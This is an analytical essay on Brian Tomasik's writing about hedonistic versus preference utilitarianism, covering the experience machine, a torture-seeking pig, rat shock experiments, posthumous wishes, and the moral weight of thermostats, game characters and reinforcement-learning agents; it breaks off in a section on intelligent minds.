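# Brian Tomasik's essay "Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism"

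## The two theories, and how Tomasik moved between them

*Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) is an essay by Brian Tomasik, an American writer on ethics who co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a very large scale. The essay concerns an old dispute within utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the right act is whichever does the most good, counting everyone it affects. The dispute is about what that good consists of. In the original version of the theory, Jeremy Bentham measured it by happiness and suffering. Many later utilitarians measure it by how far people get what they want. Most economists do too, partly because they can observe what people choose.

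The essay contains passages from different years, and they don't all agree. Tomasik based it on a piece he wrote in 2006, when he was about nineteen, made major additions in October 2013 and last updated it on 16 April 2017. He does not mark which passages go back to 2006, though the section on his personal views is dated 2013 and a postscript records a conversation from 15 December 2013. He has collected his writing since 2006 on the site Essays on Reducing Suffering. In *History of this website*, published there, he explains that he edits his pages constantly, often leaves the revision incomplete, and does not necessarily agree with everything he wrote a few years ago.

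### Feelings and wants

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the best balance of happiness over suffering, counting everyone. The philosopher Bernard Gert gave much the same definition on the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers (2006). Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act best fulfils what all affected beings want, weighted by how strongly they want it. Both views add up the good of different individuals, but they differ over what is good for one individual, a question that Parfit (1984) treated separately in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*. On a hedonistic theory, the best life for someone is the happiest one he could have, while on a desire-fulfilment theory it is the one that best fulfils his desires over its whole course.

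Most preference utilitarians do not count wants in the raw. They count idealized preferences: what a being would want if it knew more and reflected better. Someone may want lower taxes and be wrong about which society would suit him. Or take a boy who wants to become a paleontologist and grows up to choose another career. Has the man violated the boy's preference? Plausibly not, Tomasik thinks, because the boy was really predicting what he would enjoy. His idealized preference was to do whatever made him happy, and that never changed. (In a footnote Tomasik admits some sympathy for the opposite reading, on which a new ruling coalition in the man's brain has overthrown the old one.)

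There is no single correct procedure for idealizing preferences, and different procedures may give very different answers. Tomasik finds this troubling but would rather pick a plausible procedure than not idealize at all. The choice matters in the boy's case, because a procedure that turns "I want to dig up dinosaurs" into "I want whatever makes me happy" will lead a preference utilitarian to give him the same career advice as a hedonist.

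The two theories will usually agree. Tomasik guesses from introspection that his selfish preferences, which exclude what he wants for the rest of the world, match his selfish hedonic desires about 90% of the time. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, then still a preference utilitarian, said in an interview with the American magazine The Sun that most sentient beings strongly prefer to enjoy their lives and avoid pain, and that the two theories therefore overlap substantially.

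The standard case in which the two theories disagree is the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised in the 1970s. The machine gives you any experiences you like, for life, and once inside you don't know that you are in it. If it would make you happier than real life could, and your choice affects nobody else, a hedonist has to conclude that you would be better off plugged in. Many people would refuse, because they want to do things such as write a novel, not just have the experience of having done them. A preference utilitarian can accept that staying out is better for these people, because it is what they prefer.

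Hedonists often attribute the refusal to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the life one already has. If someone who refuses to plug in would also refuse to unplug on learning that their life so far had taken place in the machine, they seem to care more about familiarity than reality. This reply is plausible, but if the refusal is a mistake, idealizing people's preferences should remove it, and the two theories agree again. They conflict only if some people would still refuse after thinking clearly about it.

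Tomasik also gives two everyday examples, a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. The hedonist weighs the monk's hunger against whatever serenity he gets from the fast, and if the hunger is greater, the fast was bad for him. The preference utilitarian thinks the monk is getting what he wants, including the hunger. The monk is harder to explain away than the person who refuses the machine, because he may have fasted many times before and know exactly what it feels like.

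### Chris, Dorothy and the domino towers

Tomasik's main argument for preferences begins with a lifeless universe of stars and desolate planets. He suggests that nothing matters there because nobody exists to care about anything. He then adds one organism, Chris, who believes that his only ethical obligation is to build domino towers. Since no other ethical principle exists, there is "some quasi-universal sense" in which Chris ought to stack dominoes. Tomasik next adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to stop anyone from building domino towers, and who cares about this twice as strongly as Chris cares about building them.

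Chris and Dorothy can't both get their way, and Tomasik proposes that Dorothy's belief in some sense "exists" twice as much as Chris's and should get twice the consideration, so the towers should not be built. If Chris's concern counts as 1 and Dorothy's as 2, building scores 1 − 2 = −1 and preventing it scores 2 − 1 = +1. Extending this calculation to any finite number of organisms with finitely strong beliefs gives preference utilitarianism. The number of organisms matters as well as the strength of their beliefs, so three builders like Chris would outweigh one Dorothy, three to two.

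A hedonist can accept Tomasik's point about the lifeless universe. In a podcast by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, Singer used nearly the same thought to explain why he became a hedonist. He said that without conscious beings there would be no value in the universe, and he took this as a reason to locate value in states of consciousness. The disagreement starts when Chris arrives, because Tomasik goes from Chris's caring about towers to the towers being worth building. A hedonist will answer that Chris also brings into the universe a being who can feel content or miserable, and that the towers matter only through how he feels. Nothing in the example rules this out.

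The step to Dorothy is weaker still. An intense belief does not exist more than a faint one, just as a loud noise does not exist more than a quiet one. Without the metaphor, the claim is that stronger concerns deserve proportionally more weight. That may well be right, but it is the utilitarian principle itself, so the story illustrates the principle without deriving it. Someone with other moral views could respond to the same two-person universe by tossing a coin, dividing the land between the two, or holding that Dorothy has no right to stop Chris from playing with his own dominoes.

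Tomasik stipulates the "twice" in his story. In a later defence of negative utilitarianism on his site, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he describes almost the same scene with Alice, who prefers X to Y, and Bob, who prefers Y to X, and finds no obvious answer. Whoever judges between them has to decide whose preference to care about more, which makes the verdict partly arbitrary. He still finds it plausible that a lone individual's preference settles what is better. So in his later thinking Chris's preference still has a claim on us, but whether Dorothy's outweighs it is up to the person weighing them.

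Chris and Dorothy also hold ethical beliefs, which most animals do not. To include animals in preference utilitarianism, Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain. The mouse never thinks "I wish this pain would stop", but the pain matters to it, so Tomasik credits it with an implicit preference. A hedonist would have picked the same example, since the pain alone seems enough to make the mouse's universe bad.

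In the December 2013 conversation, a friend who favoured hedonism compared Tomasik's position to the idea that we should do whatever people collectively believe we should do. The friend had once thought this might be as close as anyone could get to an objective "should", but had since dropped the idea. Tomasik answered that his position was more like "being nice", and that he was not defending moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. The domino story is probably best read the same way. It may appeal to someone who already wants to take other beings' concerns seriously, but it cannot prove that those concerns have authority over us.

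### The Golden Rule

Tomasik's other argument starts from niceness. He wants his own preferences satisfied, which does not always mean being made happier. He told his friend that an agent that cared only about making him happy would wipe his brain of concern for suffering and fill him with drugs. He would ask it instead to do what he cares about most. Treating others the same way means giving them what they want, even if that is dominoes. Tomasik adds that the preference view better captures individual autonomy and, citing the philosopher Simon Blackburn, that some form of the Golden Rule appears in almost every ethical tradition.

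Some time after the conversation, Tomasik added a correction calling the argument "slightly circular", because "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" means "as you prefer them to do". Anyone who starts from that rule has already assumed that preferences are what matter. A hedonist could instead start from the rule that you should change others' hedonic well-being in the way that would increase your own. Tomasik concedes that this sounds somewhat weird and shortens it to "Improve others' hedonic well-being." He still likes the original rule better because he finds it simpler and more general, since it respects preferences whatever their content.

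Even "slightly" overstates the support, because the Golden Rule supports only impartiality, the idea that other people's good counts as much as mine. *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, from an online introduction to the subject, argues for impartial concern for the well-being of all sentient beings but leaves open whether well-being is happiness, desire satisfaction or something else. Choosing between them takes a further argument. Generality doesn't provide one, because the hedonist's complaint is that some preferences have no claim on us. The drug example is better and isn't circular, since you only have to consider whether you would accept happiness if it meant losing everything else you care about. But it repeats the experience machine thought experiment, so it won't persuade anyone who wasn't persuaded by that.

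### Towards preferences and part of the way back

Tomasik changed his mind about whether feelings or wants matter morally and about how suffering weighs against happiness, and the two changes are easy to confuse. By his account in Essays on Reducing Suffering, he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" before 2006 and thought it a moral priority to create new happiness. That year he read David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, and met a friend who believed that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. He came to think that happiness does not compare with the awfulness of torture. This led him to negative utilitarianism, the family of views on which reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is all that matters. Adopting it did not by itself commit him to a view on whether feelings or wants matter.

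His early instincts on that question were hedonistic. Tomasik recalls that when people turned down the experience machine, he immediately thought they had misjudged the trade. He felt the same when the philosopher Toby Ord said he would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life, which Tomasik would vehemently refuse. The friend in the 2013 conversation described ethics as an extension of the friend's own hedonism, except that pleasure is cheaper to buy outside one's own body. Tomasik recognized this as the ethics he used to hold, which someone had once called something like "selfish altruism".

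By 2013 he leaned toward preference utilitarianism because it struck him as more elegant and less arbitrary, offered a way to settle conflicts between competing values, and fitted the Golden Rule. He wrote that morality is about what others want, not what he wants. He also notes that a hedonist has a lot of freedom in deciding how bad a given pain is, whereas a preference utilitarian should generally go by what the sufferer prefers. This is presumably part of what he meant by "less arbitrary". He wrote that to hold this view he had to set his empathy aside and picture another mind as a black box that reaches a conclusion, because if he looked too closely at the conclusion he wanted to overrule it.

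Tomasik never fully converted. When the friend asked about creating new beings, Tomasik said he was only "toying with" letting everyone's desires decide the matter. He might give that approach 25% of his effort and spend the rest on what he himself wanted, a negative-leaning view.

In the essay's summary, Tomasik writes that he "may side more with idealized-preference utilitarianism". In a note above the 2013 section on his personal views, he describes it as "somewhat out of date" without specifying which part. Further down, he writes in parentheses, "I'm a negative utilitarian." This is compatible with the summary, since negative utilitarianism can be about frustrated wants as well as painful feelings. He was working on both questions in 2013. In March of that year, he was already weighing versions of the negative view in *Three types of negative utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2013), without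 knowing which he held. The summary is harder to reconcile with the note, which suggests that he had moved on from his 2013 position by 2017 at the latest.

In the essay with Alice and Bob, Tomasik writes that he personally cares more about hedonic experiences than about non-hedonic preferences (preferences about something other than one's own pleasure or pain). The essay is undated but cites work from 2022, so its current text is from that year or later, though some sentences could be older, given his editing habits.

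He does not explain the shift there. He comes closest to an explanation in another undated essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering, which also cites work from 2022. He writes that his emotional reactions drive his morality and that "intellectual elegance has to take a back seat." He is defending the priority of extreme suffering over extreme happiness, but he then applies the same test to preferences. An intense wish for paperclips, in an agent that feels nothing, counts for less with him than an equally intense wish to escape agony, because he resonates with it less. In 2013 he had treated elegance as a reason to trust the preference view and his emotions as something to keep under control. This suggests that he moved back towards feelings because he came to rank his emotions above elegance, though he does not present this as the cause.

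At least three friends have objected that this makes Tomasik's ethics too much about his own emotions, when altruism should mean treating others as they want. He had told a friend much the same thing in 2013. He now replies that even if his ethics were "sort of 'selfish'", he would be fine with it. His later view of Alice and Bob also weakens the claim that preferences are less arbitrary, although he traces that argument to an online discussion in 2013, the same year he was praising the preference view.

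He has not fully returned to the hedonistic view. He still thinks it is somewhat bad when a being's preferences are frustrated, meaning that the world isn't as the being wants it, whether or not the being notices. He also thinks enough of this frustration could outweigh moderately intense suffering. And he takes seriously the complaint that a hedonistic negative utilitarian may override a choice that someone endorses at every moment of her life. He tries to answer it with a version of the theory that depends on the sufferer's consent.

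### Singer's move the other way

In 2013 Tomasik remarked that Singer, long a prominent preference utilitarian, had shifted in the opposite direction. Singer has since described how this happened. He had come to preference utilitarianism through R. M. Hare's universal prescriptivism, which holds that moral judgements resemble commands and are neither true nor false. Hare held that people who use moral language have to prescribe for everyone alike. They must therefore put themselves in everyone's position, Singer told Wiblin and colleagues, and so take account of everyone's preferences and sum them. This is close to Tomasik's Golden Rule argument, but it is based on a theory of moral language.

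Singer gave up that theory because a person could decline to use words like "ought", and Hare could not show that this was irrational. Singer came to believe in objective moral truths, partly under Parfit's influence. He then no longer had to derive ethics from what people would prescribe, so he could ask whether satisfying a "somewhat crazy" preference is good at all. He concluded that value lies in mental states.

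Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, traces the first signs of his change of view to the 2011 edition of his *Practical Ethics*, which combined the two theories in a way he now calls awkward. While writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he became convinced that "hedonistic utilitarianism is the most defensible form of utilitarianism". In *Twenty Questions*, he credits "the final push" to her criticism of preference utilitarianism and her answer to the experience machine. In 2019 he said that he was not 100% convinced.

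Tomasik can't simply adopt this reasoning, because he doesn't believe in objective moral truths and he relies on his emotions in a way Singer would not. Singer thinks our everyday moral intuitions are mostly emotional and often unreliable. Both ended up closer to hedonism, but for such different reasons that their agreement is only weak evidence for it. Still, the worry about crazy preferences doesn't depend on moral realism, so any preference utilitarian has to answer it.

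## Wanting what hurts, and wishes frustrated without anyone feeling it

Tomasik's own example of a crazy preference is a pig whose one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. The pig hasn't misjudged what torture is like. Torture puts it in agony and gives it no great pleasure, yet its desire grows stronger while the torture lasts. A hedonist can immediately object because of the agony, but a preference utilitarian seems to have to give the pig what it wants.

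Tomasik suspects that most preferences that look perverse would disappear on idealization, but he stipulates that the pig's preference is not mistaken. He also can't use his reply to ordinary cases of wanting something without liking it, because that reply depends on a second, conflicting wish, which the pig lacks. Drug addicts, for example, crave another hit but also wish they didn't crave it. If that wish can override the craving, or at least compete with it, a preference utilitarian needn't keep supplying the drug.

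### Rats that sought out shocks

Neuroscientists have produced something a little like the pig's case in laboratory rats. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, reported that stimulating the central amygdala, a brain region that helps attach motivation to rewards and threats, could attract a rat to an object that gave it electric shocks. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed this with more rats. They used a virus to make neurons in this region respond to light. Each rat then spent up to 20 minutes a day in a box with a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire. A laser stimulated the neurons whenever the rat came within about 2 cm of the rod, and touching the rod gave a mild shock. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, so a rat could easily keep away.

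Over the first three days, the stimulated rats took about 14 shocks per session. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, took fewer than two. When the experimenters put a barrier across the box, the stimulated rats climbed over it and touched the rod 10 to 12 times in a session. They still often jerked their paws or mouths away from the shocks. On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and they took only two or three shocks. On the fifth it came back on, and they took about 11. (These results come from 45 rats in two groups. Stimulating two other types of neuron, in 12 further rats, produced no attraction.)

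The rats didn't seem to be after the laser alone. They could have had it without shocks by sitting next to the rod, but none did, and the laser didn't attract them to a similar rod that carried no current. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shocks added to the attraction when combined with the laser stimulation. They also caution that the rats may have wanted the rod and not the shocks, which may have stayed unpleasant.

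That falls short of a pig that wants agony, and none of the tests measured enjoyment directly. But the experiment makes the pig harder to dismiss as a philosopher's invention, because it shows that an animal can recoil from something and go straight back to it.

### Elections in the brain

Tomasik deals with the pig by treating a brain as an electorate. Its subsystems and neurons push for different actions, and the coalition with the most support wins. If you are tired but want to reply to a comment online, part of your brain votes for bed and part votes for staying up. If staying up gets 55 of 100 votes and bed gets 45, the preference for staying up has a net strength of 55 − 45 = 10.

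When a hand is in scalding water, far more neurons vote, and nearly all vote the same way. If 1,000 votes split 95–5, 950 favor pulling the hand out and 50 oppose it, a net of 900. The preference is stronger both because the margin is wider and because there are more votes; the same split among 100 votes would give a net of only 90. (The 55–45 split is Tomasik's, but the numbers of votes are only illustrative.)

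Normally, counting the separate votes gives the same net figure as looking only at the outcome. Tomasik then imagines an artificial mind in which the emotional centre's message has its sign flipped on the way to the motivational centre. Suppose the vote is 950 to 50 against torture. The message leaves as −900 and arrives as +900, so the creature pursues torture as eagerly as you would pull your hand out of the water. We would infer from its behaviour a preference of 900 for torture, even though the net vote was 900 against. Tomasik calls this a "rigged election" and thinks we should care mostly about what the electorate felt. He suggests that the pig's behaviour similarly distorts its feelings.

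The rats fit this account fairly well. The laser changed what they approached, but they still flinched, and they began avoiding the rod almost as soon as the laser was off.

The case is harder if the pig's wiring is fine but it has a second, larger system, with no feelings of its own, that casts 2,000 votes for torture. The hedonic system still votes 950 to 50 against, so torture wins by 2,050 to 950. Tomasik allows that we might sometimes side with non-hedonic subsystems, depending on whether they look like real members of the electorate or like "voter fraud". In the 2013 conversation he told his friend that preference utilitarianism would probably not endorse torturing the pig, depending on which parts of its brain count and how robust the desire is. That gives him an answer when the pig's wires are crossed, but when the vote for torture is fair, he would have to accept the torture or find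 some reason to discount the winning votes.

### A kick in the knee

Looking behind people's choices also raises a problem, which Tomasik calls neural authoritarianism. Suppose we could see that your neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik's intuition is that we shouldn't kick you anyway, because this would violate your liberty, though he feels sorry for the neurons that miss out on the rides. In the reverse case, you want to take the kick and go to the park, but your neurons would dislike the kick more than they would enjoy the roller coasters. Here he is more inclined to say that you should not be allowed to go through with it.

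In both cases your neurons disagree with you, and Tomasik leans towards sparing your knee. He would side with you against the neural majority in the first case and with the majority against you in the second, so neither respect for your choices nor respect for the majority can explain both judgments. His intuitions seem to follow his negative utilitarianism instead.

Tomasik argues against overriding people because our second-guessing could easily be less accurate than their own introspection. Even if it were more accurate, people might resent the control, and authoritarian leaders could abuse it. These are good reasons in practice, especially as he doubts that neural votes often diverge much from people's choices. But a hedonist could give both reasons, and neither would apply if we had a perfect brain scanner and an incorruptible official. A preference utilitarian would want to say that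 your refusal counts because it is yours, but that is hard to say once the preferences that count belong to parts of your brain.

### Whether this is still a preference theory

Tomasik describes the electorate view as a blend of the two theories because its voters are mainly, though not only, the hedonic parts of the brain. A defender of preferences might reply that the line between the theories is more definite. If the view counts every vote, whatever it is for, it remains a preference theory, though one that must sometimes approve of torturing the pig. If it gives non-hedonic votes less weight because they are non-hedonic, then which preferences matter depends on feelings, and the hedonist has won the argument about the pig.

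Tomasik also tries to bring the theories together by suggesting that hedonic experience may itself be a kind of preference. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition, people feel pain without finding it unpleasant. This kind of pain doesn't seem very bad to him, so he infers that an important part of what makes ordinary pain bad is the desire, perhaps only implicit, for it to stop. In what he calls cartoon form, pleasure fulfils the preferences of Freud's id, the part of the mind that contains basic drives, and suffering frustrates them. The superego, which contains our moral standards, has its own preferences. Hedonists and preference utilitarians would then disagree mainly about whose preferences to count.

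A hedonist can agree that pain isn't bad for people with asymbolia, because hedonism holds that unpleasantness is what's bad, and these patients feel none. We can't tell from asymbolia whether unpleasantness is the desire for a sensation to stop or a feeling that causes that desire.

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) defends the first answer. On his account, to take pleasure in something is to want it for its own sake and, at the same time, believe that you have it. He once wanted Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, and hated them when he got them. He says he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so this was not a case of getting what he wanted without enjoying it. If he is right, the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same theory.

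Heathwood also discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and takes a boring, arduous job. Heathwood says the man isn't well off, even though he gets what he wants. Being bored involves wanting to be doing something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires. These must outweigh his one satisfied desire, because otherwise he wouldn't be badly off and that desire wouldn't be satisfied.

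Part of this applies to the pig. If agony involves an intense wish for it to stop, the pig has at least two desires, and torture frustrates one of them. But the pig wants torture, not a bad life, so its wish for torture could be the stronger of the two without contradiction. Heathwood's account would then imply that the pig enjoys its torture on balance, which Tomasik's description seems to rule out.

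Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a way out by distinguishing being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that only genuine attraction bears on how well off we are. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees turned off. Turning them on does the man no good. If the pig's drive is like this, torture does it no good either. The rats are harder to classify because they hovered over the rod and chewed it, which looks more like attraction than mechanical habit. If that isn't genuine attraction because the rats didn't enjoy it, then whether a desire counts again depends on enjoyment.

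### The diary and the deathbed wish

In Heathwood's 2006 theory, it is enough to believe that you have what you want. But many preferences, like those of people who refuse the experience machine, are satisfied only if that belief is true, so they can be frustrated without anyone feeling anything.

Tomasik asks you to imagine being at a friend's house while she takes a shower. Her diary is on the shelf, marked private. Is it wrong to read it if you can be sure that nobody will ever find out?

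A hedonist can point out that you can rarely be so sure, and that snooping may change how you treat her or make you more likely to snoop again. A hedonist who judges acts by general rules can add that a practice of reading other people's diaries causes a lot of harm. If you stipulate that there are no such side effects, a hedonist who judges each act by its own consequences has no objection left. A preference utilitarian still has one, because your friend wanted nobody to read her diary and you have read it. Tomasik pictures such preferences as invisible strings that we step on and break when nobody is there to see. For a preference utilitarian, her wish counts in itself, but it doesn't settle the matter, because your curiosity is a preference too.

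The deathbed wish is a similar case with more at stake. A dying grandfather tells you, and only you, that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, you will legally inherit some of the money, which you can give to important charities. Hedonistic and preference utilitarians can both count the damage done by lying and by weakening the custom of honouring dying wishes. Preference utilitarians can also count the wish itself, though the needs of the people the charities would help may still outweigh it. Tomasik finds the case hard. He would think it wrong if others disregarded his own wishes about the world, and he is inclined, without being sure, to extend this to everyone, even though it seems strange that you could wrong a dead man through something he will never know about.

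Heathwood disagrees. On his 2006 theory, the grandfather benefited while he was alive from believing that you would carry out his wish, and nothing you do now can make his life better or worse. You may still have a duty to him, but it must rest on something other than his welfare.

Giving weight to the wishes of the dead creates its own problems. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, imagines that Tom has inherited the family house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If past preferences count by their strength, Tom should keep the house, even though his sister would now prefer that he sell it. A more extreme example compares a world of living beings who are getting the experiences they want with an empty world where everything is as its dead inhabitants wished. By the same reasoning, if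 the dead were numerous enough and their wishes strong enough, we should preserve the empty world.

Parfit replies that many desires are conditional on our still having them later. The sister's old wish may therefore have lapsed, but the grandfather's wish isn't conditional in this way, because he made it knowing that he would be dead. Rønnow-Rasmussen also considers counting only the pleasure people take in getting what they want. This avoids the problem of the dead, but it also excludes a parent's wish for her children to be happy whether or not she ever hears of it.

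Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, defends a theory that falls between these positions. It proposes that our attitudes make something bad for us if we are disposed to take displeasure in it, and good for us if we are disposed to take pleasure in it. In one of his examples, a vain violinist who hates being ignored plays at a party where nobody listens. She is too absorbed to notice and never finds out, but Pallies thinks being ignored is still very bad for her. By the same reasoning, reading the diary is bad for your friend if the thought of it would upset her. And since he holds that motivation without feeling doesn't count, the pig's wish gives us no reason to torture it. These verdicts are attractive together, though someone convinced that unfelt events can't harm us will reject the one about the violinist for the same reason as the one about the diary. It is also less clear what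 the theory implies about the grandfather, who no longer has any dispositions when you break faith with him.

Tomasik connects the diary example with killing. Singer argued that killing a person against their will is wrong even if it is painless and they never realize it, because it violates their preference to go on living. This makes sense only if a preference can be frustrated without its holder noticing. A hedonist has more grounds to object here than in the diary case, since death also takes away whatever happiness the person would have had, but that objection doesn't depend on the person's preference to live.

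Singer did not extend the argument to animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time. Tomasik asks why a mouse that can have an implicit preference for its pain to stop could not also have an implicit preference against dying. He raises the question to challenge his own earlier assumption that killing animals painlessly is not wrong. One possible answer is that the mouse feels its pain now, while its death lies in a future it may be unable to represent.

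### Counting wishes twice, and wishes nobody is thinking about

If preferences about the world count, so do preferences about other people, and counting those can mean counting the same good twice. Suppose 100 villagers each care about everyone else's headaches a tenth as much as about their own. Curing one villager's headache is worth 1 to her and 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 to her neighbours, or 10.9 in all. Curing the equally bad headache of a hermit, whom nobody else cares about, is worth only 1. The villager therefore has a much stronger claim to treatment, just because other people care about her.

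Tomasik agrees that this seems weird but suggests that it may seem so because our world is not like that. Judging by their behavior, most people direct much of their concern toward themselves. If the villagers cared a thousandth as much about each other's headaches as about their own, the extra value would fall to about 0.1. The distortion would then be small, but the hermit would still get lower priority.

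The obvious remedy is to leave out what people want for others. As Heathwood notes in his 2019 paper, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered only what a man desires for himself when discussing what is good for him. This restriction would still count your friend's wish about her diary, since it concerns her own privacy, but it would exclude the wish Tomasik cares about most, for less suffering in the world. A broader rule that counted only preferences about one's own experiences would exclude the diary wish too.

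Another problem is how many preferences a person has. You presumably prefer not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, though you have probably never thought about it. Tomasik calls such a preference passive, as opposed to an active one that you are feeling now. We seem to have infinitely many passive preferences, nearly all of them satisfied. If each satisfied one adds something to the value of a life, it is unclear how we could add them up.

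Even becoming aware of a satisfied desire doesn't seem to make someone better off. Heathwood discusses Fred Feldman's example of Lois, who overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She thinks that she wouldn't want that either. Her day is no better, even though she now has one more satisfied desire than if she had heard nothing.

Tomasik wonders whether most passive preferences reduce to a few basic ones, such as not being injured or frightened. That would help with the elephant, and a general wish for privacy could cover the diary. But he doesn't say how to group them, and the totals will depend on the grouping. Hedonists avoid this problem because they count feelings only when they occur. A preference utilitarian could count only active preferences, but your friend in the shower is probably not thinking about her diary, and someone asleep is not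 thinking about wanting to stay alive.

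## Thermostats, aliens without feelings and AI systems

A preference utilitarian also has to decide which things have preferences. Tomasik starts with a simple case, a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees Celsius. He asks whether opening the windows to let in cold air violates its preference, and whether gravity prefers balls to be on the ground.

Tomasik suggests that "preferences" really means the desires of an agent, especially a conscious one. But he sees no sharp line between agents and other things. A thermostat senses its surroundings and acts to keep them a certain way, and you could describe animals and people as very complicated thermostats that also have feelings, thoughts and memories. We could decide that nothing counts without some minimum of these extra features. If we don't, he finds it natural to give the thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight. He thinks thwarting ten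 million thermostats would probably be better than leaving a single mouse shivering for half a minute.

Most hedonists would give the thermostat no weight, because it feels nothing. For the same reason, they needn't worry that microscopic processes, which behave a little like thermostats, might dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. Tomasik raises this worry and replies that a digital thermostat, with its small computer and display, is much more complex than a chemical bond, and that complexity plausibly adds weight. But a single drop of water contains more than a billion trillion bonds. His reply works only if weight falls faster than numbers rise as processes get simpler, and he offers no rule that would guarantee this.

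### Game characters and programs trained by reward

Tomasik's hedonism extends to systems almost as simple, because he thinks sentience comes in degrees. In an essay about video-game characters on his site Reducing Suffering, he writes that if human sentience is a boulder, a present-day character's might be a grain of sand. Some characters track their own health, pass information between parts of their program and plan a route to a goal, all of which animals do in vastly more elaborate ways. The walking mushrooms in Super Mario Bros. only turn round when they hit an obstacle, so you can describe them as you would a bouncing ball. The Hammer Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, which makes it more natural to say that they want to hit him. Tomasik guesses that game characters matter about as much as plants, though a few very elaborate ones may approach the simplest insects.

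Tomasik doesn't think that a character's low weight makes its suffering mild. He separates how bad something is for a creature, S, from how much the creature counts, w, and adds up w × S over all creatures. Some people hold that pains below a threshold, such as pinpricks, never add up to anything serious. If there is such a threshold, Tomasik would compare it with S alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a character has a weight of 0.000001, being shot has an S of 100, and the threshold is 10. Because 100 is above the threshold, each shooting contributes 0.0001 to the total, and a billion shootings contribute 100,000, as much as equally severe suffering in a thousand creatures with a weight of 1. If he compared the threshold with w × S instead, each shooting would fall below it, and a billion shootings would contribute nothing.

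Tomasik regards consciousness as something we attribute to physical systems, and he thinks pain has no objective size that we could compare between minds. This lets him say that something can be agony for a creature that barely feels, though a hedonist could object that this is impossible. He admits that he gives simple creatures less weight out of a "prejudice" in favour of complex and intelligent things. Hedonists who think there is a fact about how much a creature suffers can't use his method.

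They might still accept one of his arguments about reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) gave the programs of the time "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance", partly because reinforcement learning closely resembles the way animals learn from reward and punishment. He argued that even someone who thinks a thing is either conscious or not should allow some chance that these programs have experiences that matter.

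Tomasik had come to this view recently. When a friend suggested in 2009 that simple agent-like Python scripts might matter slightly, he thought the idea was crazy. He changed his mind as he learned more neuroscience, and by early 2014 he had applied his new view to video games.

### Aliens, companies and rocks

Tomasik also imagines conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. A preference utilitarian has to care at least somewhat whether they succeed, which may seem preposterous. Tomasik points out that if we were those aliens, we would really care about the digits. A hedonist would care only about how the aliens feel, and could make them just as happy with a convincing fake printout.

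Companies also pursue goals strategically, and a company's goals need not match the conscious desires of anyone who works there. Should a preference utilitarian care about the company as well as its staff? Tomasik says he doesn't, though he isn't sure this view would survive further reflection. He is more inclined to care about an alien that pursues goals without being conscious. He suggests this may be because he can imagine being the alien better than being the company.

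That isn't a good reason. There is nothing it is like to be a non-conscious alien, so anyone who imagines being one adds feelings that the alien lacks. Tomasik warns against a similar mistake in the essay on game characters, where he suggests that some minds may be too different from ours for us to imagine being them. He has better reasons available. The staff already count, so counting the company may count the same interests twice. It is also unclear where a collective agent begins and ends. If you put a question to the United States, for example, a particular person writes the answer. But these reasons only support giving companies less weight, rather than no weight at all. A company is far more complex than a thermostat, and Tomasik gives even the thermostat a tiny weight. In the essay on game characters, he accepts that anyone moved by goal-directed behaviour may have to care a tiny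 bit about corporations too.

The friend in the December 2013 conversation objected to caring about agents without feelings and couldn't see how something that produces no feeling could be more or less valuable than a rock. Tomasik replied that such an agent's goals are valuable to the agent, even if they aren't valuable to the friend. He wondered whether people with little empathy find ordinary altruism equally hard to motivate.

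The reply does identify a difference, since an alien has plans you can thwart and a rock has none. But the friend was asking whether anything can be valuable to an agent that feels nothing, and Tomasik assumes it can. The comparison with unempathic people doesn't help, because someone who ignores a crying child is ignoring a feeling that exists. We also have practical reasons to compromise with capable agents whether or not they feel anything, and Tomasik isn't sure he is separating these reasons from concern for the agents themselves.

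### Clever minds that feel nothing, or only pleasure

Perhaps every highly intelligent agent is conscious. Tomasik suggests that emotion consists of systems that register changes in expected reward, express drives, and plan and reflect on how to satisfy them. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would seem to have such systems. He guesses that if human emotion contains anything else, the rest still has value without it, like a jigsaw puzzle missing a few pieces. He also cites Murray Shanahan, who argues that responding to completely new situations requires many parts of the brain to work together and share information widely. According to global workspace theory, this widespread sharing makes us conscious.

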